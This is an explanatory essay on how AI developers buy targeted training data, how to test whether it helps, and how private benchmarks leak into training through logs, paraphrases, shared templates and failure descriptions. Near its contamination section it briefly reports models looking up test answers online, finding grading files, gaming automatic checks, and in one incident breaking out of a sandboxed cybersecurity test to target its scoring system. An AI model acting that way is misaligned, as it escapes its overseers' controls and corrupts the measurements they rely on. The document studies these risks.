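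Before delivery, somebody should attempt each task from its instructions alone. If a competent person fails, the task may be missing a detail that its author took for granted. Automatically generated tasks need checks too. In *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote new mathematics problems and other models rated each one several times for accuracy and solvability. The system kept only problems with enough "perfect" ratings and no "bad" ones. A reasoning model then answered each remaining problem repeatedly, and the system kept those where at least half the answers agreed. Agreement doesn't prove an answer correct, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

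Prices reflect this labour. Suppliers quote as much as 1,000–3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a complex office task. Some datasets are sold only to the developer that helped to design them, while others are sold to several buyers, which spreads the cost. A supplier can rarely sell similar material to the same developer twice. 虎嗅 reports that a developer may rework 100,000 purchased examples into 300,000 of its own, so after selling it data on one branch of law, the supplier has to move on to another.

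### Whether a model can learn from a task

An accurate, realistic and expensive task can still teach a particular model nothing. The developer or supplier can check whether a task is useful by having the model attempt it many times before training.

Suppose a model tries each of 20 new tasks once and solves none. That could mean that the tasks are hopeless, or that it solves them rarely. If the chance of success on one try is p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

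1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task within 32 tries, it has about a 1.1% chance on each try. With one try at each of 20 such tasks, it would score zero about 80% of the time. But the model does sometimes solve such tasks, and training can make the successful approach more common.

If 256 tries produce no success, the outlook is much worse. A model with a 1.1% success rate would solve the task at least once in 256 tries 94% of the time. A single unsolved task could still be an unlucky exception, but if all 20 tasks go unsolved in 256 tries each, the average success rate is probably below 0.06%. The model may lack some knowledge or step that it can't learn from practice alone. The tasks could also be broken, as were many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 kept failing, so it makes sense to have a person solve a few before buying more.

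Successes matter because of how reinforcement learning works. Liang and colleagues used a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt i receives a reward r, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the method calculates an "advantage" A:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so training makes answers like the successes more likely and answers like the failures less likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the attempts use computing time without teaching the model anything.

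At a success rate of 1.1%, only about one in twelve groups of eight attempts contains a success, whereas at 25%, nine in ten groups contain both successes and failures. So the tasks that looked promising at 32 attempts may need more attempts per group, worked examples beforehand, or easier versions to start with. Liang and colleagues kept only the synthetic problems that the model solved in roughly 25% to 75% of attempts.

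Guessing can spoil the procedure, because a model that picks at random among four options will almost certainly hit the right one within 32 tries. Liang and colleagues told their problem-writing model to avoid multiple-choice questions. A supplier that uses an automatic check in an environment faces a similar risk, because a model may find a way to pass the check without doing the work.

However, a model that fails a problem on every attempt can still learn from worked examples, even though practice alone produces no successes to reward. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a partly trained model from Baidu that solved none of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, within 128 tries each. The team then trained it on worked problems that combined the operations it had difficulty with, such as counting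 cases while keeping track of several constraints. Afterwards it solved 8 of the 30 problems (26.67%) within the same number of tries.

### Targeted against untargeted data

Almost any sensible training data in a subject may improve a model, so a higher score after buying targeted data doesn't show that the targeting helped. A fair comparison, called an ablation, trains one copy of the model on targeted data and another on the same amount of ordinary data from the same field. EvalTree made this comparison using held-back items from the test it had used to find the weaknesses, and the gain from targeted data was about 2.5 times the gain from ordinary data.

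CRAFT, with its 13 separate tests, is a stronger trial of whether such gains carry over. Gupta and colleagues diagnosed their four models on PRBench and aimed for 1,000 training examples per run. For the targeted runs, a language model wrote 40 prompts for each weak skill. For the untargeted runs, it started from tasks drawn at random from the same pool. The same teacher model wrote all the answers. The final tests used multiple-choice, classification, extraction and numerical questions, so familiarity with PRBench's long answers couldn't explain the gains. The average scores were as follows:

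| Model | Finance, untargeted | Finance, targeted | Law, untargeted | Law, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 51.0 |

Training on the targeted data gave a higher average score than training on the random data in every comparison. The difference averaged about 3 points, but it was under 1.5 points in half of the comparisons. The targeted data also lowered scores on some individual tasks relative to the random data. In finance, it raised Qwen3-8B's score by 10 points on judging the sentiment of financial text but lowered it by 12 on questions that combine tables with prose. A developer who wanted a model to read company accounts would have done better with the random data. The tables don't include the models' scores before training,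 so they don't show whether either dataset improved a model overall.

*SwS*, Liang and colleagues' weakness-driven system, reports larger gains against a weaker baseline. It first trains a model on an existing set of mathematics problems and records which ones the model fails to learn. A problem counts as a weakness if the model's accuracy on it never reaches 50% in any round and tends to fall as training goes on. This is stricter than a low score on one test because it excludes problems that ordinary training would have fixed. The system then extracts the concepts behind the failures and recombines them into new problems, with each subject's share proportional to its failure rate. If geometry has three times the failure rate of algebra, it gets three times as many new problems.

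The team made 40,000 new problems for each of its Qwen2.5 models. On average over eight mathematics tests, the 3B model (with about 3 billion adjustable numbers) scored 2.5 points higher than a copy trained for the same number of steps on only the original problems. The gain was 10.0 points for the 7B model and 7.7 for the 32B model. But the 3B and 7B copies trained repeatedly on about 12,000 problems, while the models given new problems had 40,000 more. Some of the gain could therefore come from variety rather than from targeting weaknesses. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed a run with 40,000 new problems on randomly chosen topics.

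Part of the 7B model's 10-point average gain also comes from single attempts at very small tests. On the 2024 AIME, its score rose from 10.0% to 26.7%, which is five more problems out of 30. Averaged over 32 attempts, the gain was 3.8 points. Using the 32-attempt averages for both years of the AIME lowers the overall gain from 10.0 to about 8.3 points. That is still a substantial improvement, and the model improved on several tests that were not used in the diagnosis, though all of them were in mathematics.

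The Baidu experiment comes closer to a fair comparison. Li and colleagues trained one copy of their model on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) weighted towards its weaknesses, and another on 10 billion unweighted tokens from the same pool. General performance hardly changed. But the most important result, the large gain on AIME, appears to be measured against the model before this training rather than against the unweighted copy, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the weighting.

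Choosing data for a target predates these experiments. *SkillRater* (2026) cites LESS (2024), which selects influential examples for a particular purpose, and later work on matching a model's initial training data to target tasks.

CRAFT provides the best of this evidence, which suggests a modest benefit that varies a lot between models. But that evidence comes from small open models and machine-written examples, while the firms in this business sell expert-written material to developers with far stronger models. Whether a gain of 3 points on a finance test would justify the firms' prices depends on what the model is for. The benefit could be larger if experts supply knowledge that no teacher model has, but it could be smaller if strong models have fewer broad weaknesses left to target.

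### Building a skill or resembling the test

Yunzhong He has seen this problem both as a co-author of CRAFT and as a researcher at a company that sells data and runs leaderboards. In his interview with TMTPost, he describes a test as a measure of the gap between what a model can do and what people want it to do, and says the data that closes the gap is closely tied to how the test measures it. He says a supplier that produces large amounts of material much like the leaderboard is "Bench-maxxing", his term for raising the score for its own sake. But he also says that a developer has to pick out some dimension of a skill to improve it, and that data that trains that dimension will inevitably have something in common with a test of it. He concludes that people in the field have to find a balance.

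The narrow version of the training data for the missing order number would be hundreds of conversations with online shoppers who forget their order numbers, each ending in phrasing that the grader scores highly. A broader version would include hotel guests who leave out their dates, tenants who don't say which appliance has broken, and customers who have given every detail and just want an answer. Both would probably raise the score on the evaluator's 200 tasks. The narrow version might raise it faster, because every conversation would be about something the test covers.

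*AutoTrainess* (2026) shows how much it can matter whether training data resembles the test. It describes an AI agent that trains small models by itself. One set of its instructions tells it to match the training data to the format and mix of the target benchmark. Without those instructions, Qwen3-4B improved only modestly on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat requests, and its score levelled off much lower than with them. The experiment measured success on ArenaHard itself, so the extra gain from the instructions could reflect better conversation, a closer fit to the benchmark, or both.

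The same project also tested instructions for using evaluation results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. With the instructions, the agent added examples for the model's remaining weaknesses, such as procedural guidance and safety in several languages, and made another substantial gain late in the run. Without them, it mostly kept the same data and tried different training settings and random seeds. The diagnosis clearly helped the agent choose what to try next, but the new examples were "benchmark-shaped", so this result doesn't separate improved skill from the effect of training on examples that resemble the test either.

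Yiyou Sun, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who was interviewed alongside He, is less worried about developers chasing scores. Sun works on Agents' Last Exam, a test built with more than 300 experts that covers 55 occupations. Sun thinks models became good at programming so quickly partly because it had so many tests with easily checked answers. If the questions represent useful work, he argues, a model that gets better at them is also better for its users.

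That is convincing when the test covers most of what users need. A shop whose customers all resemble the evaluator's 200 would have no reason to mind the narrow conversations. But most users of a general model are unlike that shop, and a few hundred private tasks can include only a small part of what they will ask. CRAFT responds sensibly to this problem by letting the data generator see examples from the diagnostic set but measuring the result on different tests with different formats. A developer can do the same with its own tests before deciding how much data to buy.

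### What buyers test before they pay

A buyer can run its own ablation on a sample of the data. Starting from the same version of its model, it trains one copy on its usual mixture and a second for the same number of steps with part of that mixture replaced by the supplier's sample. Replacing data is fairer than adding it, since extra training might help regardless of what the data contained. A third copy, trained with ordinary data from the same field in place of the sample, would show whether the targeting is worth its price. The buyer then tests all the copies on the weak skill and on everything else it cares about, because a model that has learned to ask for order numbers may also have started asking for information it already has.

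Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have begun to check each supplier's data this way and permanently drop suppliers whose data fails. It also describes much cruder checks, in which buyers look over the data by eye or try it on a very small model. One order for 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions started at 50 yuan a question, but after subcontractors took their cuts, the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan. Since buyers usually inspect only 3–5% of a delivery, outsourcing firms polish the first 5% and fill the rest with text from automated scripts.

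This trick works only if the buyer inspects the part the supplier expects. If 95% of a delivery is filler, a random sample of 20 questions will almost always include several filler questions. Random inspection takes little effort, but it catches only bad work. A well-written dataset can still be useless to a particular model, and the buyer has to do a training run to find out. Deliveries go through repeated acceptance checks, and Huxiu reports that buyers can reduce or cancel an order that falls short.

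Even a careful ablation may give the wrong answer. On a test of 400 items, with accuracy around 70%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3 points if the buyer compares only their total scores. A real gain of 3 points could easily disappear in one comparison and look like 6 in another. Comparing the models item by item reduces the error. Training also adds variation, and details of the test run can too. In CRAFT's main results, Qwen3-4B averages 53.0 in law with targeted data, but a separate table in the same paper gives 50.4 for the same model and method. That 2.6-point difference is larger than half of the gains from targeting.

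This helps to explain a complaint in Huxiu that one developer will train on a batch and praise it while another finds the same batch useless. But both developers could also be right, because their models may have started with different weaknesses. Suppose one model solves a set of practice tasks half the time and another solves them 98% of the time. With eight attempts per task, the second model gets all eight right on about 85% of the tasks and learns nothing from those. Liang and colleagues made a separate set of problems for each model for much the same reason.

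Data that helped one buyer may not help a second, who may already own similar data, or may have tried the batch on a small model and then trained a large one that didn't need it. The two buyers may also grade differently. Cai points out that a score depends partly on the software the model uses to do the task, and treats a result from one setup as one sample from a range of possible scores that perhaps nobody has measured. Data can also go out of date, when newer models can already solve examples that were difficult for older ones. A supplier's report that its data helped another customer is therefore useful mainly if that customer had a similar model and training mixture.

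Cai reports that the large laboratories each work with 20 to 30 suppliers because they don't trust any one supplier to keep up quality as orders grow. Having that many also lets a laboratory compare suppliers on the same model.

### The case for one firm doing both jobs

A developer that hires one firm both to test its model and to make training data can learn which data to buy without seeing the test. It receives training conversations about missing details, while the evaluator keeps the 200 test tasks secret. If a separate supplier made the conversations, the evaluator would have to explain the failures to that supplier, either by writing a summary, which would lose detail, or by sharing some of the tasks, which would expose them to another company.

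Good diagnosis can save a developer from buying data it doesn't need. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, further training improved nearly all of a model's scores but cut its result on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, by almost half, to 25.14. When the team read the answers, they found that the model often gave the correct one and then kept writing, because a setting in the training software had stopped it from learning the marker that ends an answer. Correcting the setting, with no change to the data, raised the score to 66.44. A developer who looked only at the scores might have bought reasoning data instead.

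Small developers have the most to gain from buying this kind of help. A company with ten engineers can't map 80 or 90 fields of use, keep a team for each group of skills and test two dozen suppliers against one another, as a large laboratory can. It may not employ anyone who could tell a misunderstood tax rule from a careless calculation. At 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, 500 well-chosen conversations would cost about $70,000 to $210,000. That is a lot for a small company, but less than it would spend on several thousand conversations in the hope that some of them addressed the right problem. Selling the same dataset to several buyers would lower the price further.

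Two separate firms could also do much of this. The evaluator could give the developer a written list of weaknesses, and the developer could take it to any supplier. In *SwS*, the model that wrote the new problems received only a subject and a set of concepts, not the failed problems, and the trained models still improved. The data generators in *EvalTree* and *CRAFT* received items from the diagnostic set. None of the three studies compares data made from a written description with data made by someone who has seen the items, so there is no good estimate of what a developer would lose by splitting the work between two firms.

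The loss is probably small for a simple weakness, such as a missing order number, because a supplier could understand it from one sentence. It would be greater if, for example, a valuation memo failed on a judgement that the rubric takes a page to explain. In that case, a firm that both runs the tests and writes the training data can target the data better, because its writers know what the secret test items require.

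## How a private test can reach the training data

An evaluator can keep its whole test off the web and still let information about it into a model's training data. In the most direct case, the questions themselves end up in a training file. In the least direct, a supplier who has never seen the questions writes practice material from a summary of what the model got wrong, which is what the developer paid for. Keeping the test secret does much to prevent the first case but very little to prevent the second.

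### Questions in the developer's logs

Running the customer-service test sends its 200 secret questions to the developer's servers. NOHARM, a test of medical advice, works the same way for every entrant. According to ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, an entrant provides the address of a server that stays available for at least 72 hours, and the organisers' software sends it the full text of each case. The organisers promise not to keep the entrant's access details, but the entrant could save the text of the cases.

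Without the answer keys or rubrics, the logs are more useful for some tasks than for others. If a customer leaves out an order number, the right reply is obviously to ask for it. The 40 criteria the evaluator will use to grade a legal memo are much harder to infer from the request, though a developer could pay lawyers to write a good answer.

An evaluator that tests a model on the developer's servers gives the developer its questions, even if it keeps them from the public. The questions might then enter the training data by accident, if an engineer samples customer traffic for training and forgets to leave out the evaluator's account. Someone who wanted to cheat could search the logs for that account. The evaluator can ask for zero data retention, a promise that the company will delete the questions after answering them, as Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did with the makers of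 the clinical search tools tested in *First, do NOHARM*. But it can't inspect the servers to check that the questions were deleted. If the developer has published the model's files, the evaluator can avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers. A developer can also have the questions by agreement, as OpenAI did with much of FrontierMath, a mathematics test that it paid for.

### Copies made by staff and contractors

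The evaluator's staff and contractors may have the answer keys and rubrics as well as the questions. A lawyer who wrote a test task in March and is asked for ten training tasks in April could resubmit the old one with the names changed, especially if the firm pays by the task. A firm that stores test and training tasks in the same system could also deliver a test task by mistake. There seems to be no public case of either at a firm that tests models and sells training data, but this is weak reassurance because almost nobody outside such a firm could compare the two sets.

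Careful developers do make this kind of mistake. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a public test of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported a score on that test and has since corrected the error.

A model that has trained on a whole test file may recite it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes how the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from HumanEval, a public programming test, and then wrote out the next four in order, including their reference solutions and even a misspelling, "examble". Secrecy protects a private test from this kind of accident, because a developer that collects text from the web won't come across the file. It doesn't stop insiders, so the evaluator also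 has to limit who can open the file and keep it away from the people who prepare deliveries of training data.

### Paraphrases and near-duplicates

Rewording a test item is enough to get it past the simplest filters. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items. The model then scored about as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

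Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether such training also raises scores on items that nobody has reworded. They call a training example a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, even if the two look different. They split three public tests in half, trained Olmo 3 on worked solutions to copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and measured its accuracy on both halves. The half without duplicates stands in for a private test. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

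| Test | Before | Exact copies: copied half | Exact copies: other half | Semantic duplicates: duplicated half | Semantic duplicates: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

MuSR is a set of questions about mystery stories that a program built from logical outlines. Training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of the questions raised its accuracy on the other half by about 22 points. Its accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles didn't change, which suggests that it had learned something specific to MuSR. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles before and after training, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement. Some of the gain on MuSR may also have come from the training data's worked solutions, which a much stronger model had written.

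The other two tests gave different results. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, training on semantic duplicates of half the problems raised accuracy on the other half by 7 points. It also raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model had probably learned some programming. On ZebraLogic, paraphrased puzzles made almost no difference, and more heavily altered ones lowered scores on both halves. These results are the hardest to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic.

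In a second experiment, the team mixed 500 semantic duplicates of items from one half of MuSR with 9,500 ordinary examples, roughly as a developer might mix in a small purchase of targeted data. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than copies trained on ordinary examples alone. Part of Olmo 3's lead arose because the comparison copy's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

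A supplier could write near-duplicates of test items on purpose, or a language model could produce them without anyone intending it. The program that wrote EvalTree's training problems, for instance, was given five items from the diagnostic part of the test each time. Near-duplicates can also arise by coincidence. Spiesberger and colleagues searched parts of Olmo 3's training data and found at least one semantic duplicate of every MBPP problem and of 75.9% of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers often write. Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from rewording its items, but it doesn't stop a supplier who can read the test or prevent coincidental duplicates.

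### Shared templates, source documents and skill lists

An evaluator can keep every test item out of the training data it sells and still reuse the materials it wrote the test from. For example, it may have written its customer-service tasks from a template such as "the customer wants a refund and has left out one detail". If the experts who write the training conversations use the same template, the model practices the same kind of task that is on the test. Sharing a list of skills reveals less about the test, because the writers learn only which abilities to cover.

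The documents used to write a private test can reveal its answers. Angulo and colleagues describe a private test of clinical genomics built from published case reports. The test itself stays private, but the reports are on the web, and a model trained on them may have memorized which gene caused which disease. A firm that builds both test tasks and training tasks from the same client's files would create the same problem, even if the files had never been public. NOHARM is better protected because its cases come from doctors' correspondence at Stanford and the team changed the details of each one.

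This can happen without any mistake or dishonesty. Reusing a template saves money, and Mercor advertises that the same network of experts is behind its tests and its catalogue. Keeping the items secret doesn't prevent it, because the people who wrote the test already know the template and the sources.

Public tests that come with a training set give some idea of the effect, because developers may train on questions from the same source as the test questions. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models (giving them a short round of extra training) on the training sets of standard medical tests consistently raised their accuracy on the held-out questions. Fine-tuned models could also fill in answer options that the researchers had removed, a sign of memorising. The higher accuracy could come from more medical knowledge, familiarity with the style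 of the exam, or both.

### Released and private cases in NOHARM

Wu and colleagues used NOHARM to test what a developer can gain from data closely related to a private set. NOHARM is a medical benchmark with 100 core cases from ten specialties and ten altered versions of each case. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A model loses marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out an important one. The team released some of the cases and kept the rest private. Models that did well on one part generally did well on the other (correlation 0.95).

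Wu and colleagues then built two systems to exploit the released cases. They put the cases into the prompt of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, so that it could consult them while answering. They also fine-tuned MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model from Google, on the same cases. Both systems scored nearly 100% on the released cases and clearly lower on the private ones (the paper charts the scores but doesn't give the figures in its text). The team concludes that training on the released cases would be easy to detect and unlikely to change a developer's private score much. None of the other models they tested showed this pattern.

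The first conclusion follows from the experiment, but the second needs another comparison. The released cases are about as close to same-recipe data as possible, with the same hospital, reviewers and rating scale. If training on them had raised the private score, training on a supplier's new cases might do so too. But a gap between the two scores doesn't show whether the private score rose. Suppose the model had scored 40 on both parts before fine-tuning, then 98 on the released cases and 50 on the private ones. It would have the large gap that Wu and colleagues treat as a sign of overfitting, but it would also have gained 10 points on cases it had never seen.

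Both systems were also built to memorise, whereas a supplier of training data would try to teach something that carries over to new cases. The MuSR result shows that even training on exact copies can carry over, at least when a program has generated all the items from similar outlines. A hundred real consultations spread over ten specialties have less in common, which may explain why memorising some of them helped so little with the rest.

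### Data written from descriptions of the failures

The more detailed a description of a model's failure is, the more it reveals about the private test. "The model seldom asks for missing information" reveals little, because it could have come from any list of skills. "When a customer returning a cracked blender leaves out the order number, the model invents one" is almost the test item itself, and a supplier who wrote ten conversations from it would produce ten near-duplicates of that item. The person who writes the description decides how much detail to include, and a developer who wants useful data has reason to ask for more.

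Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score by some means other than the ability the test is supposed to measure. By that standard, practice with many kinds of missing detail would be legitimate teaching, while practice with only missing order numbers would be contamination, even though both could start from the same one-sentence description.

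This, too, can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Keeping the test private doesn't prevent it, because the person who writes the description can read the items. The leakage also accumulates, so after a few rounds of testing and buying, the supplier could have written training material for most of the 80 original failures without copying a task.

### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can find answers during the test, without training on them. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in late 2025 that evaluators had caught models doing this. Scale AI found that blocking one website, which hosts many public tests, cut performance by about 15%. NIST doesn't specify whether that figure covers all the questions or only those with answers on the site. In tests on real software projects, models also found later versions of the code in the project's records.

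Search results vary in how much they reveal about a test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes web addresses that identify the test, pages that supply context for the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer, which let the agent copy the answer instead of working it out.

Secrecy helps because it leaves no published copy of the test for a model to find. It doesn't help if the answer to a medical question is in a published case report, or if the evaluator has left the grading file in the workspace where the model is running. Both are the evaluator's mistakes. More capable models may also get past the barriers around a test. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and into another company's systems. OpenAI, which was running the test, first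 said the breach had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found the models had been targeting the scoring system. This was one incident, with safety settings deliberately relaxed, so it doesn't indicate how often such breaches might happen.

### Whether a private set closes only one route

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types by the safeguard each one bypasses. The examples below apply these types to the customer-service test.

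| Type | What reaches the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any wording | One of the 200 tasks appears in the training data |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | The model has trained on the returns policy from which the evaluator wrote the tasks |
| Temporal | An event that settled the answer later | A task asks which product the shop will recall, and the model's training data includes news of the recall |
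| Distributional | The pattern the items share | The model has practised on hundreds of new conversations with a missing order number |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The model finds the grading file in the simulated order system |

One paper argues that holding out a private test set prevents only direct contamination. This is partly true by definition, because the paper calls contamination direct, rather than derivative, if holding the test out would have prevented it. The rule works for a public test that ends up on the web. It is harder to apply to a firm that hides its test from everyone else but lets its own writers paraphrase it. A paraphrase counts as direct contamination, but hiding the test didn't prevent it.

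Angulo and colleagues therefore overstate how much secrecy protects a test when the evaluator also sells data. They do require that the test set stay isolated, but an evaluator breaks that condition whenever it sends questions to a developer or shows them to the people who write training data. They also understate how well secrecy prevents lookups. They themselves write that an unpublished set is compromised once it becomes reachable online, which implies that keeping it offline offers some protection.

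They are right about the distributional type, which covers most same-recipe data. With this type, the test items can stay secret while the developer buys hundreds of new examples of the same pattern. They propose choosing a set of harmless changes before scoring, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant sentence, and reporting how far the score falls when the evaluator makes them. A large fall would suggest that the model relies on the template. But a supplier that varied names and numbers in its training data would have prepared the model for those changes.

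The categories are also hard to apply. Two outside coders used them to check what 29 reports and papers disclosed about contamination, and their agreement was poor (weighted kappas of 0.00 to 0.35 for individual questions, where 1 is perfect). They often disagreed about whether the acquired type applied at all. None of the 38 documents in the full set addressed all five types.

### Why the usual checks miss same-recipe data

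The oldest check looks for shared wording. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 searched for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a test and the training data. Suppose a secret task begins "My blender came with a cracked jug and I want my money back", and a training conversation begins "The kettle you sent leaks, so please refund me". These openings have no words in common, although they call for the same response. Spiesberger and colleagues identified pairs that were semantic duplicates, then ran several developers' published filters on them. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

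Embeddings, the lists of numbers that EvalTree used to group items by meaning, should do better. The usual measure of how similar two embeddings a and b are is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the training data that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, 60–85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, so a filter with that threshold would also remove a fair amount of non-duplicate material. For CodeForces, the most similar training example was a duplicate only 28.4% of the time. The problem would be worse for customer-service data, because nearly every conversation is about an order, a fault or a refund.

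Even a perfect filter for duplicates wouldn't solve this. In the MuSR experiment, the training data contained duplicates of one half of the test and none of the other. A filter checking only for duplicates of the other half would have removed nothing, yet accuracy on that half rose by about 22 points. Training on the non-duplicate examples with the most similar embeddings hardly changed the score, so high similarity is a poor guide to which data will raise a score.

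The firm that sells the data is in the best position to run these checks because it has both the test and the data it delivered, but it also has the most reason to find nothing. The developer has the training data but not the test, and an outsider usually has neither.

A marker string, or canary, is a long random code that the evaluator puts in its test files. If a model later assigns that code a much higher probability than other random codes of the same length, it has probably trained on the files. Anyone who wants to hide the exposure can delete the code first, so the method mainly catches accidents (engineering blog tianpan.co, 2026). It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. Newly written conversations would not contain the code, even if they closely followed the test.

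A related method checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a test's questions in their original order than in a shuffled one, which would suggest that it was trained on the test file. Ryu (2026) used this and three other detectors to audit medical models that also read images, and reports that some of them failed under controlled conditions. Checking question order cannot detect training on new questions that are not in the test.

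Evaluators can instead write twins of the test items, as Scale did with GSM1k, and check whether the model scores lower on them. Comparing scores on NOHARM's released and private cases works in much the same way. On MBPP, this method would have exposed the training on exact copies, since accuracy was 63.0% on the copied half of the test and 48.8% on the other half. On MuSR, the two figures were 87.9% and 87.3%, so twins would have revealed almost nothing, even though the model had trained on exact copies of half the test.

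Twins don't reveal training on same-recipe data because they come from the same recipe. If a model learns from 500 purchased conversations how the evaluator's customers leave out order numbers and which answers the evaluator's grader prefers, it will do better on both the old tasks and the twins. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a different test of the same ability, chosen so that the model already scores well above chance. For the customer-service model, that could be a set of hotel bookings with missing dates, written by another firm and graded by people who have never seen the first test.

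## What a higher score on the same test shows after the data has been bought

In the customer-service example, the model completed 120 of the 200 secret tasks before the developer bought training data and 145 afterwards. Even if no task, paraphrase or template reached the training data, the rise of 12.5 percentage points would be hard to interpret, because the evaluator decided what to teach the model by looking at those same 200 tasks.

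A test score is an estimate. The evaluator uses 200 customers to work out how often the model would succeed with all the customers who could have been on the test. This works if the items are a random sample and nobody used them to make the model. In that case a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that the score is wrong by more than ε:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

With n = 200 items, the score is within 9.6 points of the true value at least 95% of the time. If the evaluator tests k models that developers had finished beforehand, the bound on the probability that any score misses by more than a given margin is multiplied by k. Even with 1,000 models, all the scores are within about 16 points of their true values at least 95% of the time. But the calculation no longer holds once a developer uses one result to decide how to build the next model, because that model depends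 on the items.

### How much reuse can inflate a score

Most of the theory comes from machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit answers to the same test again and again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant who knows nothing about the subject could raise their score on a test of yes/no questions. The contestant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The kept submissions have slightly more right answers than chance would give, and the vote combines these small advantages. On 200 questions, the final score would be about 61% after 50 random submissions and about 71% after 200, but the contestant would still get 50% on new questions.

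Blum and Hardt prove that the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of rounds and n is the number of items. Quadrupling the number of rounds can therefore double the error, and offsetting that increase takes four times as many items.

A test score can overstate a model's accuracy even when nobody cheats. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common procedure. She has 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 variables, none of which is related to the answer. She keeps the 500 variables that look most useful in training and also point the same way in the test data, then builds a simple model from them. The model scores over 63% on the test, although its true accuracy is 50%, because she used the test data to help choose the variables.

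A developer that buys data three times a year goes through far fewer rounds than these contestants, but each round can reveal much more than a score. Dwork and colleagues account for this by counting the bits of information revealed. If someone chooses a model after learning b bits about the test, the upper limit on the chance of a large error is multiplied by 2^b. A score out of 200 contains just under 8 bits, which widens the 95% margin from 9.6 points to about 15. A list of which tasks the model passed contains 200 bits, which widens the margin to 60 points, too wide to guarantee anything useful. This is a worst case, since people writing sensible training conversations won't encode the whole list in them. But the formal guarantee no longer holds once the people who make the data have read through the failures.

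### Limiting what each round reveals

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a "reusable holdout", a test set that people can consult many times because a program restricts what they learn from it. It needs a second set that they can study freely. For each new model, the program, called Thresholdout, does the following:

1. It scores the model on both sets.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns the score on the open set. The analyst learns only that the sets agree.
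3. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, it returns the score on the hidden set with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with the useless variables, a threshold of 4 points kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true accuracy. An evaluator could use its diagnostic set as the open set and its sealed set as the hidden one. But with 200 items in each, far fewer than the proof requires, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance differences would often exceed a 4-point threshold and use up the budget.

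Blum and Hardt's simpler method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The reasoning, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle, is that researchers care only whether they have improved on the previous best. In the practical version, the margin is s/√n, where n is the number of test items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new model and the previous best.

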